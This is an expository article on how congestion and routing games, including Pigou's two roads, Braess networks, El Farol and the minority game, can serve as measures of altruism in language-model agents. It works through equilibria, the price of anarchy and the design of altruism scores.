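# Congestion and routing games as measures of altruism in language-model agents

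## Congestion games, selfish equilibrium and the system optimum

A congestion game is a mathematical model of players who share resources that get worse with use. Each player picks one or more resources. The cost of each resource depends on how many players picked it, and a player's total cost is the sum over the resources they picked. If the resources are the links of a network and each player picks a route from an origin to a destination, the model is a routing game. The usual example is commuters on roads, and another is packets on a data network. The game theorist Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973 and proved that every such game with finitely many players has at least one stable outcome in which no player chooses at random.

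Researchers have begun to use language models as the players in congestion games, partly because theory gives two reference points in advance: the outcome that selfish players settle into and the outcome with the lowest total cost. These differ in many congestion games. If a group of language-model agents lands between them, its distance from the selfish outcome might seem to measure how much the agents care about one another.

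### Selfish equilibrium

With finitely many players, a stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can lower their own cost by changing alone. If players choose at random with fixed probabilities, the equilibrium is called mixed. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) uses a game that has both kinds. Eighteen players choose between two identical routes, each of which costs 210 plus 10 for every player on it. Any split of nine and nine is a Nash equilibrium at a cost of 300 each, because anyone who switched would be the tenth player on the other route and have a cost of 310. The game also has a mixed equilibrium in which every player chooses a route by tossing a fair coin.

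A single car makes little difference on a real road, so it is often easier to treat traffic as infinitely many players, each too small to affect any travel time. Such traffic is at a Wardrop equilibrium when all the routes in use take the same time and no unused route would be quicker, a condition Wardrop stated in *Some Theoretical Aspects* (1952). *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) cites a proof that the Nash equilibrium of a network game approaches a Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows.

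A "selfish equilibrium" is the Nash or Wardrop equilibrium of players who count only their own cost. The word "selfish" is needed because players who also counted other people's delays would have Nash equilibria of their own.

### The system optimum and Pigou's two roads

Wardrop's second criterion was to choose routes so that the average journey time is as low as possible. This is the system optimum, the set of choices with the lowest total journey time over all players. He thought the equal-times rule was more likely in practice, since drivers who can save time by switching will tend to do so. In the one hypothetical three-route case he calculated, the average journey time was only slightly lower at the optimum than under the equal-times rule.

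The standard example of a larger gap has two roads and goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) credits him as probably the first to notice that selfish routing is inefficient. According to *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (2013), he wanted to show that industries with decreasing returns needed a tax on output, and the roads only later became the starting point for the analysis of traffic.

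In the modern version, one unit of traffic travels from one town to another by either of two roads. The first road always costs 1. The second costs $x$, the share of the traffic on it. Since $x$ can never exceed 1, the second road is never the worse choice, so selfish drivers all take it. With all the traffic on it, the second road also costs 1, so the average cost is 1.

Now suppose a planner could assign the roads. With a share $x$ on the second road, the average cost is

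$$x \cdot x + (1-x)\cdot 1 = x^2 - x + 1,$$

which is lowest at $x = 0.5$, where it equals 0.75. Half the traffic pays 1, as before, and the other half pays only 0.5. Selfish traffic ignores a cost that the planner counts: each traveller on the second road slows down everyone else on it. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, split the true cost of adding a little traffic to a road into the delay that the newcomers suffer and the delay that they impose, and call the latter the "conscientious" term. On Pigou's second road the newcomers suffer $x$ and impose another $x$. A population that counted both in full would see a cost of $2x$ there against 1 on the fixed road, and would stop filling the second road at exactly one half. The system optimum is thus the equilibrium of travellers who weigh other people's delay as heavily as their own. Travellers who gave it some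 smaller weight would come to rest somewhere between one half and everyone.

The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst selfish equilibrium divided by the total cost at the system optimum. In Pigou's example it is 1/0.75, or 4/3. The Braess network, in which an added link raises everyone's cost at the selfish equilibrium, can also reach 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that no network exceeds this ratio, provided there are infinitely many players and the cost of every link is linear (a constant plus a multiple of the traffic).

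Correa and Stier-Moses give a short version of the proof. Write $f_a$ for the equilibrium traffic on link $a$, $f^*_a$ for the optimal traffic, $t_a$ for the link's cost function and $C$ for total cost. At equilibrium all traffic is on a cheapest route. If costs stayed frozen at their equilibrium values, then, no other routing could be cheaper, and that includes the optimal one:

$$C(f) \;\le\; \sum_a t_a(f_a)\,f^*_a \;=\; C(f^*) + \sum_a f^*_a\bigl(t_a(f_a) - t_a(f^*_a)\bigr).$$

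The last sum is the amount by which holding link costs fixed at their values under $f$ overstates the cost of the optimum $f^*$. When link costs are linear, each link's term in the sum is at most $\tfrac14 t_a(f_a)f_a$. So $C(f) \le C(f^*) + \tfrac14 C(f)$, which gives $C(f) \le \tfrac43 C(f^*)$.

The bound also limits the range over which a congestion game can measure altruism. In a linear network with very many players, even perfectly considerate traffic can reduce total travel time by at most a quarter from the selfish level. The range is wider when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. If the travel time on the second road is $x^4$ instead of $x$, the optimal average falls to about 0.47 while the selfish average stays at 1. With still higher powers, the ratio of selfish to optimal travel time grows without limit.

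Experiments with language models always have finitely many players. In this setting, the bound for linear costs rises to 5/2, as Sakos (2025) shows in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*. A finite game can also have several selfish equilibria with different total costs, whereas with infinitely many players, all selfish equilibria have the same total cost if costs never fall as traffic rises.

### Altruism, and being good at coordinating

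Altruism here means knowingly accepting a worse outcome for oneself so that others gain. The sacrifice is measured by the player's regret, which is how much better the player would have done in a round with the best choice, given what the others did. At Pigou's optimum, half the traffic uses the second road, and travellers on the fixed road have a travel time of 1. Any one of them could have cut this to 0.5 by switching, so each has a regret of 0.5. This sacrifice does not appear in a comparison with the selfish equilibrium, where their travel time would also have been 1.

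Sakos gives a version of Pigou's example for $n$ players, in which the travel time is $n$ on the fixed road and equals the number of players on the other, congestible road. With ten players, we can trace the sacrifice by starting with all ten on the congestible road and moving them to the fixed road one at a time.

| Players on the fixed road | Total cost | Extra cost to the last one who moved | Combined saving to those who stayed |
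|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 91 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 84 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 79 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 76 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 75 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 76 | 5 | 4 |

The first player to move has a cost of 10 on either road, so moving helps the others without leaving that player worse off. The outcomes with total costs of 100 and 91 are therefore both selfish equilibria, and a group that reaches 91 has shown no altruism. From the second player onwards, each move leaves the mover worse off. The fifth move is the last one that lowers the group's total cost.

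The same game shows why altruism and coordination are separate. Suppose ten considerate players cannot talk to each other, and each takes the fixed road to spare the others. Their total is 100, or 10 each, the same as with ten selfish players. The lowest total, 75, requires exactly five players on each road, and good intentions alone do not determine which players take which road.

A group can also do badly for reasons unconnected with selfishness. Goodyear and colleagues ran a game with two identical routes, in which nine agents on each route is both the selfish equilibrium and the system optimum, with a total cost of 5,400. No agent has to sacrifice anything to reach that split. Yet one of their sample records shows a round with 17 agents on one route and one on the other, which works out at a total cost of 6,680. When the agents saw the history of the game as a full transcript, on average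 only about 15 per cent of them were on the emptier route. When they saw the same history as a compact summary, the figure was roughly 40 per cent, much nearer to an even split. The summary made the agents better at spreading out, and it would be odd to describe that as greater altruism.

### How a language model plays

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the experimenter has to supply the whole situation as text for each move. Goodyear and colleagues ran 18 agents for 40 rounds, all using the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt for each move opens with the rules, adapted from the instructions that Amnon Rapoport and colleagues gave human subjects in a 2009 laboratory study. The rules list the network's links with their cost formulas, work through an example, and explain that each agent starts every round with 400 points and keeps whatever its journey does not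 use up.

The prompt gives the rules, then a text record of past rounds. A typical entry gives the agent's own route, the number of agents on each route and the agent's payoff. The prompt ends with a request to think step by step and return a single route name in a fixed machine-readable format. The agents do not communicate. A simulation program collects the 18 answers, computes the costs and writes the results into the prompts for the next round. The researchers set the model's "temperature" to 1, which leaves some randomness in its output, so identical prompts could produce different choices.

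The text record given to the agents can be a full transcript or a summary, can cover everyone's past moves or only the agent's own, and can report payoffs or regrets. Goodyear and colleagues tried all eight combinations and found that, with the model and the game unchanged, the format moved the agents' play towards or away from equilibrium, sometimes by a lot. A score from such an experiment therefore reflects both the model and the prompt.

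### From route choices to motives

The altruism test studied here compares how agents play a game with the game's selfish equilibrium and system optimum. If their play is closer to the optimum than selfish agents' play would be, the inference is that they give some weight to other agents' outcomes.

The weak point of interpreting departures from the selfish equilibrium as altruism is that the equilibrium depends on other assumptions besides selfishness. Game theory ordinarily takes players to be "rational", meaning that they always pursue their own objectives, and "intelligent", meaning that they know everything about the game and can draw any inference about it. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) lists both among the key assumptions of the field. When agents miss the selfish equilibrium, any of these assumptions may have failed. The altruistic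 interpretation attributes the whole discrepancy to what the agents want, so it has to assume that the other assumptions held.

Inferring altruism from route choices assumes that the agents understand the game, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. In the agents' written reasoning, Goodyear and colleagues found cases in which an agent worked out from past rounds where the others were heading and then followed them, the opposite of what a congestion game rewards. Agents with a full transcript often reacted to the latest round and neglected the rest. The researchers call these observations anecdotal and did not count how often each error occurred. Still, an agent that picks the considerate route by mistake looks the same in the totals as one that picks it out of concern for others.

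The choices also have to be deliberate. Language models tend to favour some answer labels over others regardless of content, and Goodyear and colleagues renamed two junctions from A and B to L and R to reduce that bias. Random choices are a serious problem too, because they can produce the optimal result without any altruism. If every traveller in Pigou's example tossed a fair coin, half would end up on each road, and the average travel time would be the optimal 0.75.

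Finally, a choice is evidence of altruism only if the agent has no selfish reason to make it. The free move in the ten-player game is a small example of this problem. In games with many rounds, an agent may give way now because it expects something in return later, or take the higher-cost road for a round to learn what that cost is. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulate commuters who care only about their own travel time but learn by trial and error, and note that such learners need not end up at the Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may therefore not describe how selfish agents behave while they are still learning.

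With language models, the experimenter's instructions can make route choices harder to interpret. The rules that Goodyear and colleagues gave their agents include the sentence "Your goal is to maximize your payoff". An agent would have to disobey that instruction to knowingly take a route that lowers its own payoff in order to help the others. Taking the selfish route is therefore weak evidence about how the agent would treat the others if the prompt had left the goal open.

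## Choosing a game in which altruism would show

The payoffs of a congestion game settle, before any agent has moved, whether a considerate group could end up anywhere different from a selfish one. In some well-known congestion games it could not. A game that can show altruism meets three requirements:

- The selfish equilibrium and the system optimum differ in total cost by more than the random variation between rounds.
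- Moving the group towards the optimum costs the player who moves.
- All selfish equilibria have the same total cost, so there is a single point to measure from.

If the gap is too small, the score is mostly noise. If the move leaves the agent no worse off, self-interest explains it as well as concern for others does. And if selfish players could settle at several different totals, the same result can look generous or greedy, depending on which total the experimenter compares it with. Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, points out that congestion games often have many equilibria. This is a problem only when the equilibria have different total costs. For example, eighteen drivers can split nine and nine over two identical roads in 48,620 ways, all with the same total cost.

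### Two identical roads

Goodyear and colleagues' game of 18 agents and two identical routes cannot show altruism, because the even split that selfish agents settle into already gives the group its lowest total cost. When the split is uneven, the selfish move also helps the group. With ten agents on one route and eight on the other, an agent who leaves the fuller route cuts its own cost from 310 to 300 and the group's total from 5,420 to 5,400.

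Agents who cannot agree on who goes where might each toss a coin, which is the game's mixed equilibrium. The average total is then 5,490. No other probability shared by all the agents gives a lower average, so 18 perfect altruists who cannot agree on roles could do no better than 18 selfish agents tossing coins, and the remaining 90 points measure coordination.

### The minority game

In a minority game, an odd number of players choose between two options, and only those who pick the less popular one win. Kets describes it as a simple congestion game, based on the El Farol problem and developed largely by physicists. In a common version, each winner gets 1 and everyone else gets 0, so the group does best when the minority is as large as possible.

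With 11 players, the best split is five and six, for a total payoff of 5. This split is also a Nash equilibrium. A winner who switched would lose, and a loser who switched would make the other side the majority and still get nothing. Kets gives the general result that with $2k+1$ players, a set of non-random choices is an equilibrium exactly when $k$ players are on one side. With 11 players, 924 arrangements meet this condition, and all are optimal.

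A lopsided split doesn't allow for sacrifice either. If eight players are on one side and three on the other, a player who leaves the larger side joins a minority of four and wins, and the group's total rises from 3 to 4. Whatever the split, a player can't raise the total by giving something up.

Altruism would not show under random play either. In the only mixed equilibrium where all players use the same probability, everyone tosses a fair coin, which produces 4.15 winners on average with 11 players. A fair coin is also the best common probability for the group. The shortfall from the maximum of 5 winners comes from a lack of coordination, as it did on the two identical roads.

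Some of the literature on minority games describes more even splits as "cooperation". Vemula and Biswas (2025), in *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games*, note that when players choose at random, the split fluctuates in proportion to the square root of the number of players. They speak of "emergent cooperation" when players who remember past rounds reduce those fluctuations. They also describe an earlier rule that lets players who know the size of the crowd reach the most even split very quickly. After that, nobody has a reason to move, and the same players keep winning. This result is efficient, but no player made a sacrifice to reach it.

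The baseline for selfish play is also unsettled. In *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, Kets and Voorneveld (2007) found that several standard learning processes give considerably different predictions for the minority game. A group's total would therefore depend on how its members learn, even if all of them cared only about winning.

### El Farol

The El Farol game is a harder case. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, named it after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide independently whether to go, knowing only the attendance in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 go.

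Arthur wanted to show a situation in which deduction fails. Any forecast that everyone shares proves wrong, because everyone goes if they all expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd. He gave each simulated person a few simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and each person acted on whichever rule had recently been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60. These people had no concern for one another and decided whether to go only by whether they expected to enjoy themselves.

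Arthur needed only a preference for uncrowded evenings, so his version has no payoffs and therefore no optimum to compare with. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) provides a version with payoffs for ten language-model agents. An agent that goes to the bar gets 10 if fewer than seven go and −2 otherwise, while an agent that stays home always gets 1.

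| Number at the bar | Payoff to each person there | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 46 |
| 5 | 10 | 55 |
| 6 | 10 | 64 |
| 7 | −2 | −11 |
| 10 | −2 | −20 |

The best total is 64, with six agents at the bar. Six is also an equilibrium, because anyone who left the bar would drop from 10 to 1, and anyone who joined would be the seventh and drop from 1 to −2. If there are seven at the bar and one goes home, that agent gains 3 points and the group gains 75. Self-interest can therefore explain a move that, judged by the totals, might look like the most generous in the game.

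If the agents can sort themselves into six who go and four who stay, El Farol fails for the same reason as the minority game. But there are 210 ways to choose the six, and ten identical agents who cannot talk have no obvious way to agree on one.

#### Choosing with a common probability

Suppose instead that every agent goes with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Let $P$ be the chance that at most five of the other nine go, so that there is still room for one more. Going then pays $10P - 2(1-P)$ on average, or $12P - 2$. A selfish agent is indifferent between going and staying when this equals 1, which requires $P = \tfrac14$:

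$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{9}{k}p^k(1-p)^{9-k} = \tfrac14 .$$

The solution is $p \approx 0.71$. About seven agents go on average, and the bar is overcrowded in roughly two rounds out of three. Going is worth no more than staying at home, so each agent averages 1 and the group's total averages 10, the same as if nobody ever went.

For any common probability the group's average total is

$$10\,\bigl[\,1 + p\,(12P - 3)\,\bigr],$$

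which is highest at $p \approx 0.43$, where it comes to about 42. The bar is now overcrowded in only about one round in twelve. Here there is a real gap between selfish and considerate play, and holding back has a price. When the others go with probability 0.43, going pays 8.3 on average, so each evening at home costs an agent about 7.3 points.

Restraint could therefore show in El Farol, where it would account for about 32 of the 54 points between 10 and 64. Agents cannot gain the other 22 points without some way of deciding who goes.

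#### Too many selfish totals

It is hard to decide what selfish agents would have done when a game has more than one selfish equilibrium. A group that averages 42 has done as well as perfectly considerate agents choosing at random if the baseline is the mixed equilibrium at 10, but has fallen well short of what selfish agents can achieve if the baseline is the equilibrium at 64. A large ratio between the optimum and the worst selfish equilibrium, here 6.4, does not guarantee a good test when another selfish equilibrium coincides with the optimum.

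Learners that pursue only their own payoffs can reach both ends of this range. Farago, Greenwald and Hall, in *Fair and Efficient Solutions to the Santa Fe Bar Problem*, simulated 100 agents with a bar that holds 60. An agent scored +1 for going if the bar was not overcrowded, −1 for going if it was, and 0 for staying at home. In one simulation, each agent tracked how often the bar had been uncrowded on the nights it went, and went again if the odds were good. Attendance converged to exactly 60, with each agent either always or never going, for a total payoff of 60. In another, agents gradually shifted towards whichever choice had scored higher. Attendance hovered around 60, but the agents stayed close to the mixed equilibrium, where the total payoff is near zero.

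Whitehead's *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited* reaches the sorted outcome with another kind of learning, in which players repeat choices that were rewarded and end up divided into those who always go and those who almost never do. A language-model group whose total climbs from 10 towards 64 over many rounds may only be sorting itself in this way. Average attendance helps a little to distinguish selfish sorting from considerate play, because it is six or more in both selfish equilibria of the ten-agent game, compared with only 4.3 under fully considerate random play. But averages can hide how individuals play. According to Kets, group behaviour in human experiments on congestion games often comes close to equilibrium although the individual players are not following equilibrium strategies.

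#### Risk aversion

Even low attendance has a selfish explanation. An agent who goes to the bar gets 10 if it is quiet and −2 if it is crowded, while one who stays home always gets 1. The mixed equilibrium at 0.71 holds for agents who care only about their average payoff and so accept a one-in-four chance of a quiet bar. An agent who disliked risk would want better odds and would stay home more often, even without caring about anyone else.

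If selfish agents insist on at least an even chance, their equilibrium has $P = \tfrac12$ instead of $\tfrac14$, and they go with probability 0.61. The group then averages about 28 points, more than halfway from the selfish average of 10 to the considerate average of 42.

An altruist could produce exactly the same behaviour. One more person at the bar hurts the others only when exactly six of them are already there, in which case each loses 12 points, or 72 together. If $Q$ is the chance of that, an agent who cares about average payoffs and has an altruism weight of $w$ (the weight on each other player's payoff when its own has weight 1) is indifferent when

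$$12P - 3 = 72\,w\,Q .$$

With $w = 0$ this gives the selfish probability of 0.71, and with $w = 1$ the considerate 0.43. A probability of 0.61 corresponds to $w \approx 0.16$. The choices alone don't show whether an agent is selfish and wants even odds or has a modest concern for the other nine. Pessimism can also look like altruism, because an agent that overestimates the crowd will stay away for its own sake.

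In larger groups, a small change in how often agents go out can greatly change the total. Farago and colleagues calculated the total for their 100 agents at a range of shared probabilities of going out. It is 0.5 at a probability of 0.6, roughly the mixed equilibrium, but rises to 41.9 at 0.54 and reaches its maximum of 47.8 at 0.5. Agents who stayed at home slightly more often than at equilibrium, for whatever reason, would seem to achieve most of what altruism could.

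The wording and the payoffs can also produce such a tilt. Ilami and Heydari adjusted their games in pilot runs until the group's total could rise or fall. For El Farol they chose a capacity of 70 per cent and a prompt that describes going as "usually the better choice". This made attendance fluctuate, when otherwise everyone might have ended up staying at home. These settings suited their study of how information about other agents changes behaviour, but they would be a poor basis for measuring altruism, because staying at home is the considerate act in this game and the prompt encourages going.

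### Pigou's two roads

In the ten-player version of Pigou's two-road game, the congestible road is never the worse choice for a selfish player, whatever the other nine do. A selfish player takes it even if they hate risk or expect a crowd, so neither motive can explain avoiding this road, though either could explain staying away from the bar.

The game still has a flaw. The first player to leave the congestible road loses nothing by doing so, so selfish play can produce a total loss of either 100 or 91 points. Raising the loss on the fixed road from 10 to 10.5 points per player fixes this. The congestible road is then strictly better for each player whatever the others do, so the only selfish equilibrium has all ten players on it, with a total loss of 100. The first player to leave loses an extra half point and saves the others nine points in total. The optimum still has five players on each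 road, with a total loss of 77.5.

Coordination also matters much less than in El Farol. If each of the ten agents chose the congestible road with a probability of about 0.53, without agreeing on roles, the average total would be just under 80. Restraint alone would therefore close nearly 90% of the gap between 100 and 77.5, compared with less than 60% of the corresponding gap in the ten-agent El Farol game.

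### Braess networks

A Braess network gives selfish players a similarly clear choice. The usual form has two outer routes, each with one congestible link and one fixed-cost link. The added link is a free or very low-cost bridge that creates a third route, which uses both congestible links and neither fixed-cost link. If a fixed-cost link costs more than the bridge plus a congestible link carrying every player, the bridge route has the lowest cost for each player no matter what the others do. All selfish players take it, which is how the added link raises everyone's cost.

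A player who gives up the bridge route moves from a congestible link to one with a larger, fixed deduction from their payoff, and everyone still on the congestible link earns slightly more. The payoffs make both the sacrifice and the benefit clear. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999), a survey of how to design rewards for large groups of learning agents, mentions Braess's paradox and the tragedy of the commons as outcomes that the rewards should prevent. This conflict between private reward and group total is useful in a test of altruism, provided the experimenter leaves it in place.

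In either network, an agent might take the considerate route because it chose at random or misread the rules. But in a single round, a selfish player who understands the costs has no reason to take it.

### When the price of anarchy is close to 1

Whether a network makes a good test depends on the cost formulas and the amount of traffic as well as the network's shape, because all three affect the gap. Take Pigou's roads with very many drivers, and let $x$ be the amount of traffic on the second road instead of its share. With one unit of traffic, the price of anarchy is 4/3, as before. With half a unit, everyone belongs on the second road even at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1 and the roads are useless as a test. With five units, selfish drivers put one unit on the second road and four on the fixed road, for a total cost of 5. Moving half a unit from the second road to the fixed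 road gives the optimum of 4.75, a saving of only 5 per cent.

For many pairs of roads, the gap between the selfish and optimal outcomes is small at any level of traffic. Suppose that travel time is 1 plus the share of traffic on one road, and 1.4 plus the share of traffic on the other. Selfish drivers put 70 per cent of the traffic on the first road, and everyone's travel time is 1.7. The optimum puts 60 per cent there, and the average falls to 1.68. The full range from no concern for others to complete concern therefore changes the average by only about 1 per cent. In Wardrop's three-route example, too, the average journey was only slightly shorter at the optimum.

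Ordinary randomness can easily hide a difference of that size. On the two identical roads, coin-tossing alone raised the total by 1.7 per cent. Longer experiments help only slowly, because random error falls with the square root of the number of rounds. As a fraction of the selfish cost, the gap on Pigou's roads is about 21 times as wide as the gap on this pair. An experimenter would therefore need about 450 times as many independent rounds on this pair to measure altruism equally well, if the relative variation between rounds were the same.

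Measuring route choices instead of total cost would reduce the problem, because total cost changes very little near the optimum even as traffic shifts between routes. Considerate agents would shift 10 percentage points of traffic on this pair of roads, compared with 50 on Pigou's, so the effect is five times smaller in route choices and 21 times smaller in total cost. But a mild preference for one route name could also produce a 10-point shift, and a longer experiment would not average that away.

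The verdicts below assume that agents know the costs and cannot communicate.

| Game | Gap larger than the noise? | Does the considerate move cost the mover? | One selfish total? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical roads | No | No | No: 5,400, or 5,490 with coin-tossing | Unsuitable |
| Minority game | No | No | No: 5 winners of 11, or 4.15 with coin-tossing | Unsuitable |
| El Farol, agents sorted into goers and stayers | No | No | No: 64, or 10 at the mixed equilibrium | Unsuitable |
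| El Farol, all agents using one probability | Yes: 10 against about 42 | Yes, once others hold back | Only if agents never sort themselves | Weak, since risk aversion has the same effect |
| Pigou's two roads | Yes, at the right level of traffic | Yes | Yes, if the fixed road always costs more | Suitable |
| Braess network | Yes, at the right level of traffic | Yes | Yes, if the bridge route is always cheapest | Suitable |
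| Road network with a price of anarchy near 1 | No, unless the experiment is very long | Yes | Yes, with very many drivers | Too insensitive |

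## Turning observed choices into an altruism score

An experimenter can score a group's route choices by their result or by a possible motive behind them. The share of the gap closed measures the result, which is how far the group's total cost fell from the selfish equilibrium towards the system optimum. The altruism weight $w$ describes the possible motive, which is how much a player would have to care about each of the others for the observed choices to be worthwhile. The same choices can produce quite different numbers on the two measures.

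### Both scores on Pigou's two roads

If $C_{\text{eq}}$, $C_{\text{obs}}$ and $C_{\text{opt}}$ are the total costs at the selfish equilibrium, in the experiment and at the system optimum, the share of the gap closed is

$$S = \frac{C_{\text{eq}} - C_{\text{obs}}}{C_{\text{eq}} - C_{\text{opt}}}.$$

A group's share is 0 if it does as badly as selfish players, 1 if it does as well as possible, and negative if it does worse than selfish players.

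The altruism weight needs a model of what an altruist wants. With finitely many players, an altruist minimises their own cost plus $w$ times the sum of everyone else's. This does not work directly for infinitely many travellers, because no single traveller changes anyone's delay. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, therefore use the rate at which the total cost rises as traffic is added. They compare this to the way people judge an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. On a road with traffic $x$ and travel time $t(x)$, an altruist then perceives a cost of

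$$t(x) + w\,x\,t'(x).$$

On Pigou's congestible road, where $t(x) = x$, this comes to $(1+w)x$. Travellers stop filling the road when the perceived cost reaches the 1 that the fixed road costs, so the share of traffic on the congestible road is $1/(1+w)$. The average travel time is then $1 - w/(1+w)^2$, and the share of the gap closed is

$$S = \frac{4w}{(1+w)^2}.$$

| Altruism weight $w$ | Traffic on the congestible road | Average travel time | Share of the gap closed |
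|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.92 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.84 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.78 | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.78 | 89% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.84 | 64% |

If 80 per cent of the traffic takes the congestible road, the implied weight is 0.25, meaning each traveller cares a quarter as much about other people's delay as about their own. Yet the group has closed 64 per cent of the gap, because the first travellers to leave a crowded road reduce the average travel time the most. It falls by 0.16 when the first fifth leaves, and by only another 0.09 when the next three tenths leave. Reporting that a group closed about two thirds of the gap could therefore make its members seem much more considerate than they were.

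Near the optimum, doubling the weight from 0.5 to 1 adds only 11 percentage points to the share. Above a weight of 1, the share falls because too many travellers avoid the congestible road, so a weight of 4 produces the same 64 per cent as a weight of 0.25. From the share alone, an experimenter can't tell whether too few or too many travellers avoided that road.

### The 18-player Braess network

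Goodyear and colleagues also ran their language-model agents on a Braess network. They adapted both this network and their two-route game from the same human experiment by Rapoport and colleagues. Eighteen agents travel from O to D. One outer route goes through L. Its first link costs each agent 10 times the number of agents using it, and its second link costs a fixed 210. The other outer route goes through R and has the same two kinds of link in reverse order. A free bridge from L to R connects the two links whose costs rise with use.

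Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the numbers of agents on the two congestible links. Every agent who is not on the first congestible link pays 210 for the fixed-cost link out of O, and every agent who is not on the second pays 210 for the fixed-cost link into D. The total cost is therefore $g(m_1) + g(m_2)$, where

$$g(m) = 10m^2 + 210(18 - m).$$

A congestible link costs at most 180, less than the fixed 210, so selfish agents all take the bridge route. Each agent then pays 180 twice, or 360, and the group's total cost is 6,480.

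The function $g$ is lowest at $m = 10.5$. Since $m$ must be a whole number, the best choices are 10 and 11, which both give 2,680. The lowest total is twice that, 5,360, or about 298 per agent, and the price of anarchy is 6,480/5,360, about 1.21. The number of agents on the bridge route is $m_1 + m_2 - 18$, so at the optimum it is 2, 3 or 4.

The best outcome has some agents on the bridge, even though the bridge makes selfish agents worse off. If nobody uses it and the agents split nine and nine, each has a cost of 300. An agent who then switches to the bridge route lowers its own cost by 110 and raises the costs of nine others by 10 each, so the group gains 20. A second agent, switching from the other outer route, adds another 20. Avoiding the bridge completely gives a total cost of 5,400 and closes 96 per cent of the gap, but scoring altruism by how rarely agents use the bridge would wrongly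 rank this outcome above the optimum.

#### When does it pay to leave a congestible link?

Suppose that $m$ agents are on a congestible link and one of them, travelling by the bridge route, considers switching to the fixed-cost link. The agent's own cost would rise by $210 - 10m$. Each of the $m - 1$ agents left on the link would save 10. Leaving is worthwhile for an agent whose weight satisfies

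$$w > \frac{21 - m}{m - 1}.$$

With all 18 users on the link, the agent gives up 30 points by leaving and saves the others 170, so the threshold is 3/17, or about 0.18. With 16 users left, it gives up 50 points to save the others 150, which raises the threshold to 0.33. With 11, both amounts are 100, so the threshold is exactly 1.

The same formula shows when an agent on the fixed-cost link would want to switch. Together, these conditions give a range of weights for which each level of traffic is an equilibrium. The table applies when all agents have the same weight and the two outer routes carry equal numbers of agents.

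| Agents on the bridge route | Users of each congestible link | Total cost | Share of the gap closed | Altruism weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 6,480 | 0% | below 0.18 |
| 16 | 17 | 6,200 | 25% | 0.18 to 0.25 |
| 14 | 16 | 5,960 | 46% | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| 12 | 15 | 5,760 | 64% | 0.33 to 0.43 |
| 10 | 14 | 5,600 | 79% | 0.43 to 0.54 |
| 8 | 13 | 5,480 | 89% | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| 6 | 12 | 5,400 | 96% | 0.67 to 0.82 |
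| 4 | 11 | 5,360 | 100% | 0.82 to 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5,360 | 100% | 1 to 1.22 |
| 0 | 9 | 5,400 | 96% | above 1.22 |

Route choices in the network don't distinguish weak altruism from selfishness or spite. Agents with a weight of 0.15 would all take the bridge route, and so would selfish agents and spiteful agents, whose weight is negative because they want the others to do badly. If everyone takes the bridge route, we can conclude only that no agent who understood the game and foresaw the traffic had a weight above 0.18.

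Agents also cannot expect a perfect score if they cannot agree on roles. If all 18 choose independently with the same probabilities, their best average total is about 5,442, which closes 93 per cent of the gap. They reach it by taking the bridge route about 18 per cent of the time and each outer route about 41 per cent.

The price of anarchy depends on whether the experimenter counts journey costs or the points agents have left, which is an arbitrary choice. Suppose that costs come out of an allowance of 400 points, as in the two-route game. Selfish agents keep 40 points each, while agents at the optimum keep about 102 on average. The optimum is then 2.6 times as good as the equilibrium in leftover points, but 1.21 times as good in costs. The share of the gap closed and the altruism weight are the same either way because they use differences in cost.

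### What an agent expects

An experimenter can calculate the share of the gap closed without knowing what the agents were thinking. To calculate the altruism weight, the experimenter also needs to know how many others each agent expected on each link, because agents choose at the same time. If an agent expects $K$ others on a congestible link, staying off it is worthwhile for an altruism weight above $(20-K)/K$. This threshold is about 0.18 if the agent expects 17 others and about 0.67 if it expects 12. Staying off can therefore indicate mild or strong altruism, depending on the agent's forecast.

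Experimenters could assume that agents expect the last round's traffic to repeat, but this is doubtful if the agents never see that traffic. In half of the eight prompt formats that Goodyear and colleagues tested, the record of past rounds covers only the agent's own moves. Experimenters can reasonably calculate the weight under several plausible forecasts as a precaution and see how much it changes.

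Using a single weight also treats concern for others as fixed. Chen and colleagues mention other models in which a player's generosity depends on what kind of people the others are or whether they seem to mean well. They chose the fixed weight for its simplicity and do not expect it to describe real behaviour accurately. If an agent is generous only to generous agents, a single fitted weight would be an average over situations and might predict the agent's behaviour poorly in a new one.

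### Converting the weights used in the literature

Theorists have written the altruist's objective in several ways, so an altruism parameter of 0.5 may represent much more concern for others in one paper than in another. Any of these objectives can be converted to $w$ by dividing the weight on another player's cost by the weight on the player's own cost. If an objective includes the total cost, the player's own cost is part of that total, so the weight on the total must be included in the weight on the player's own cost.

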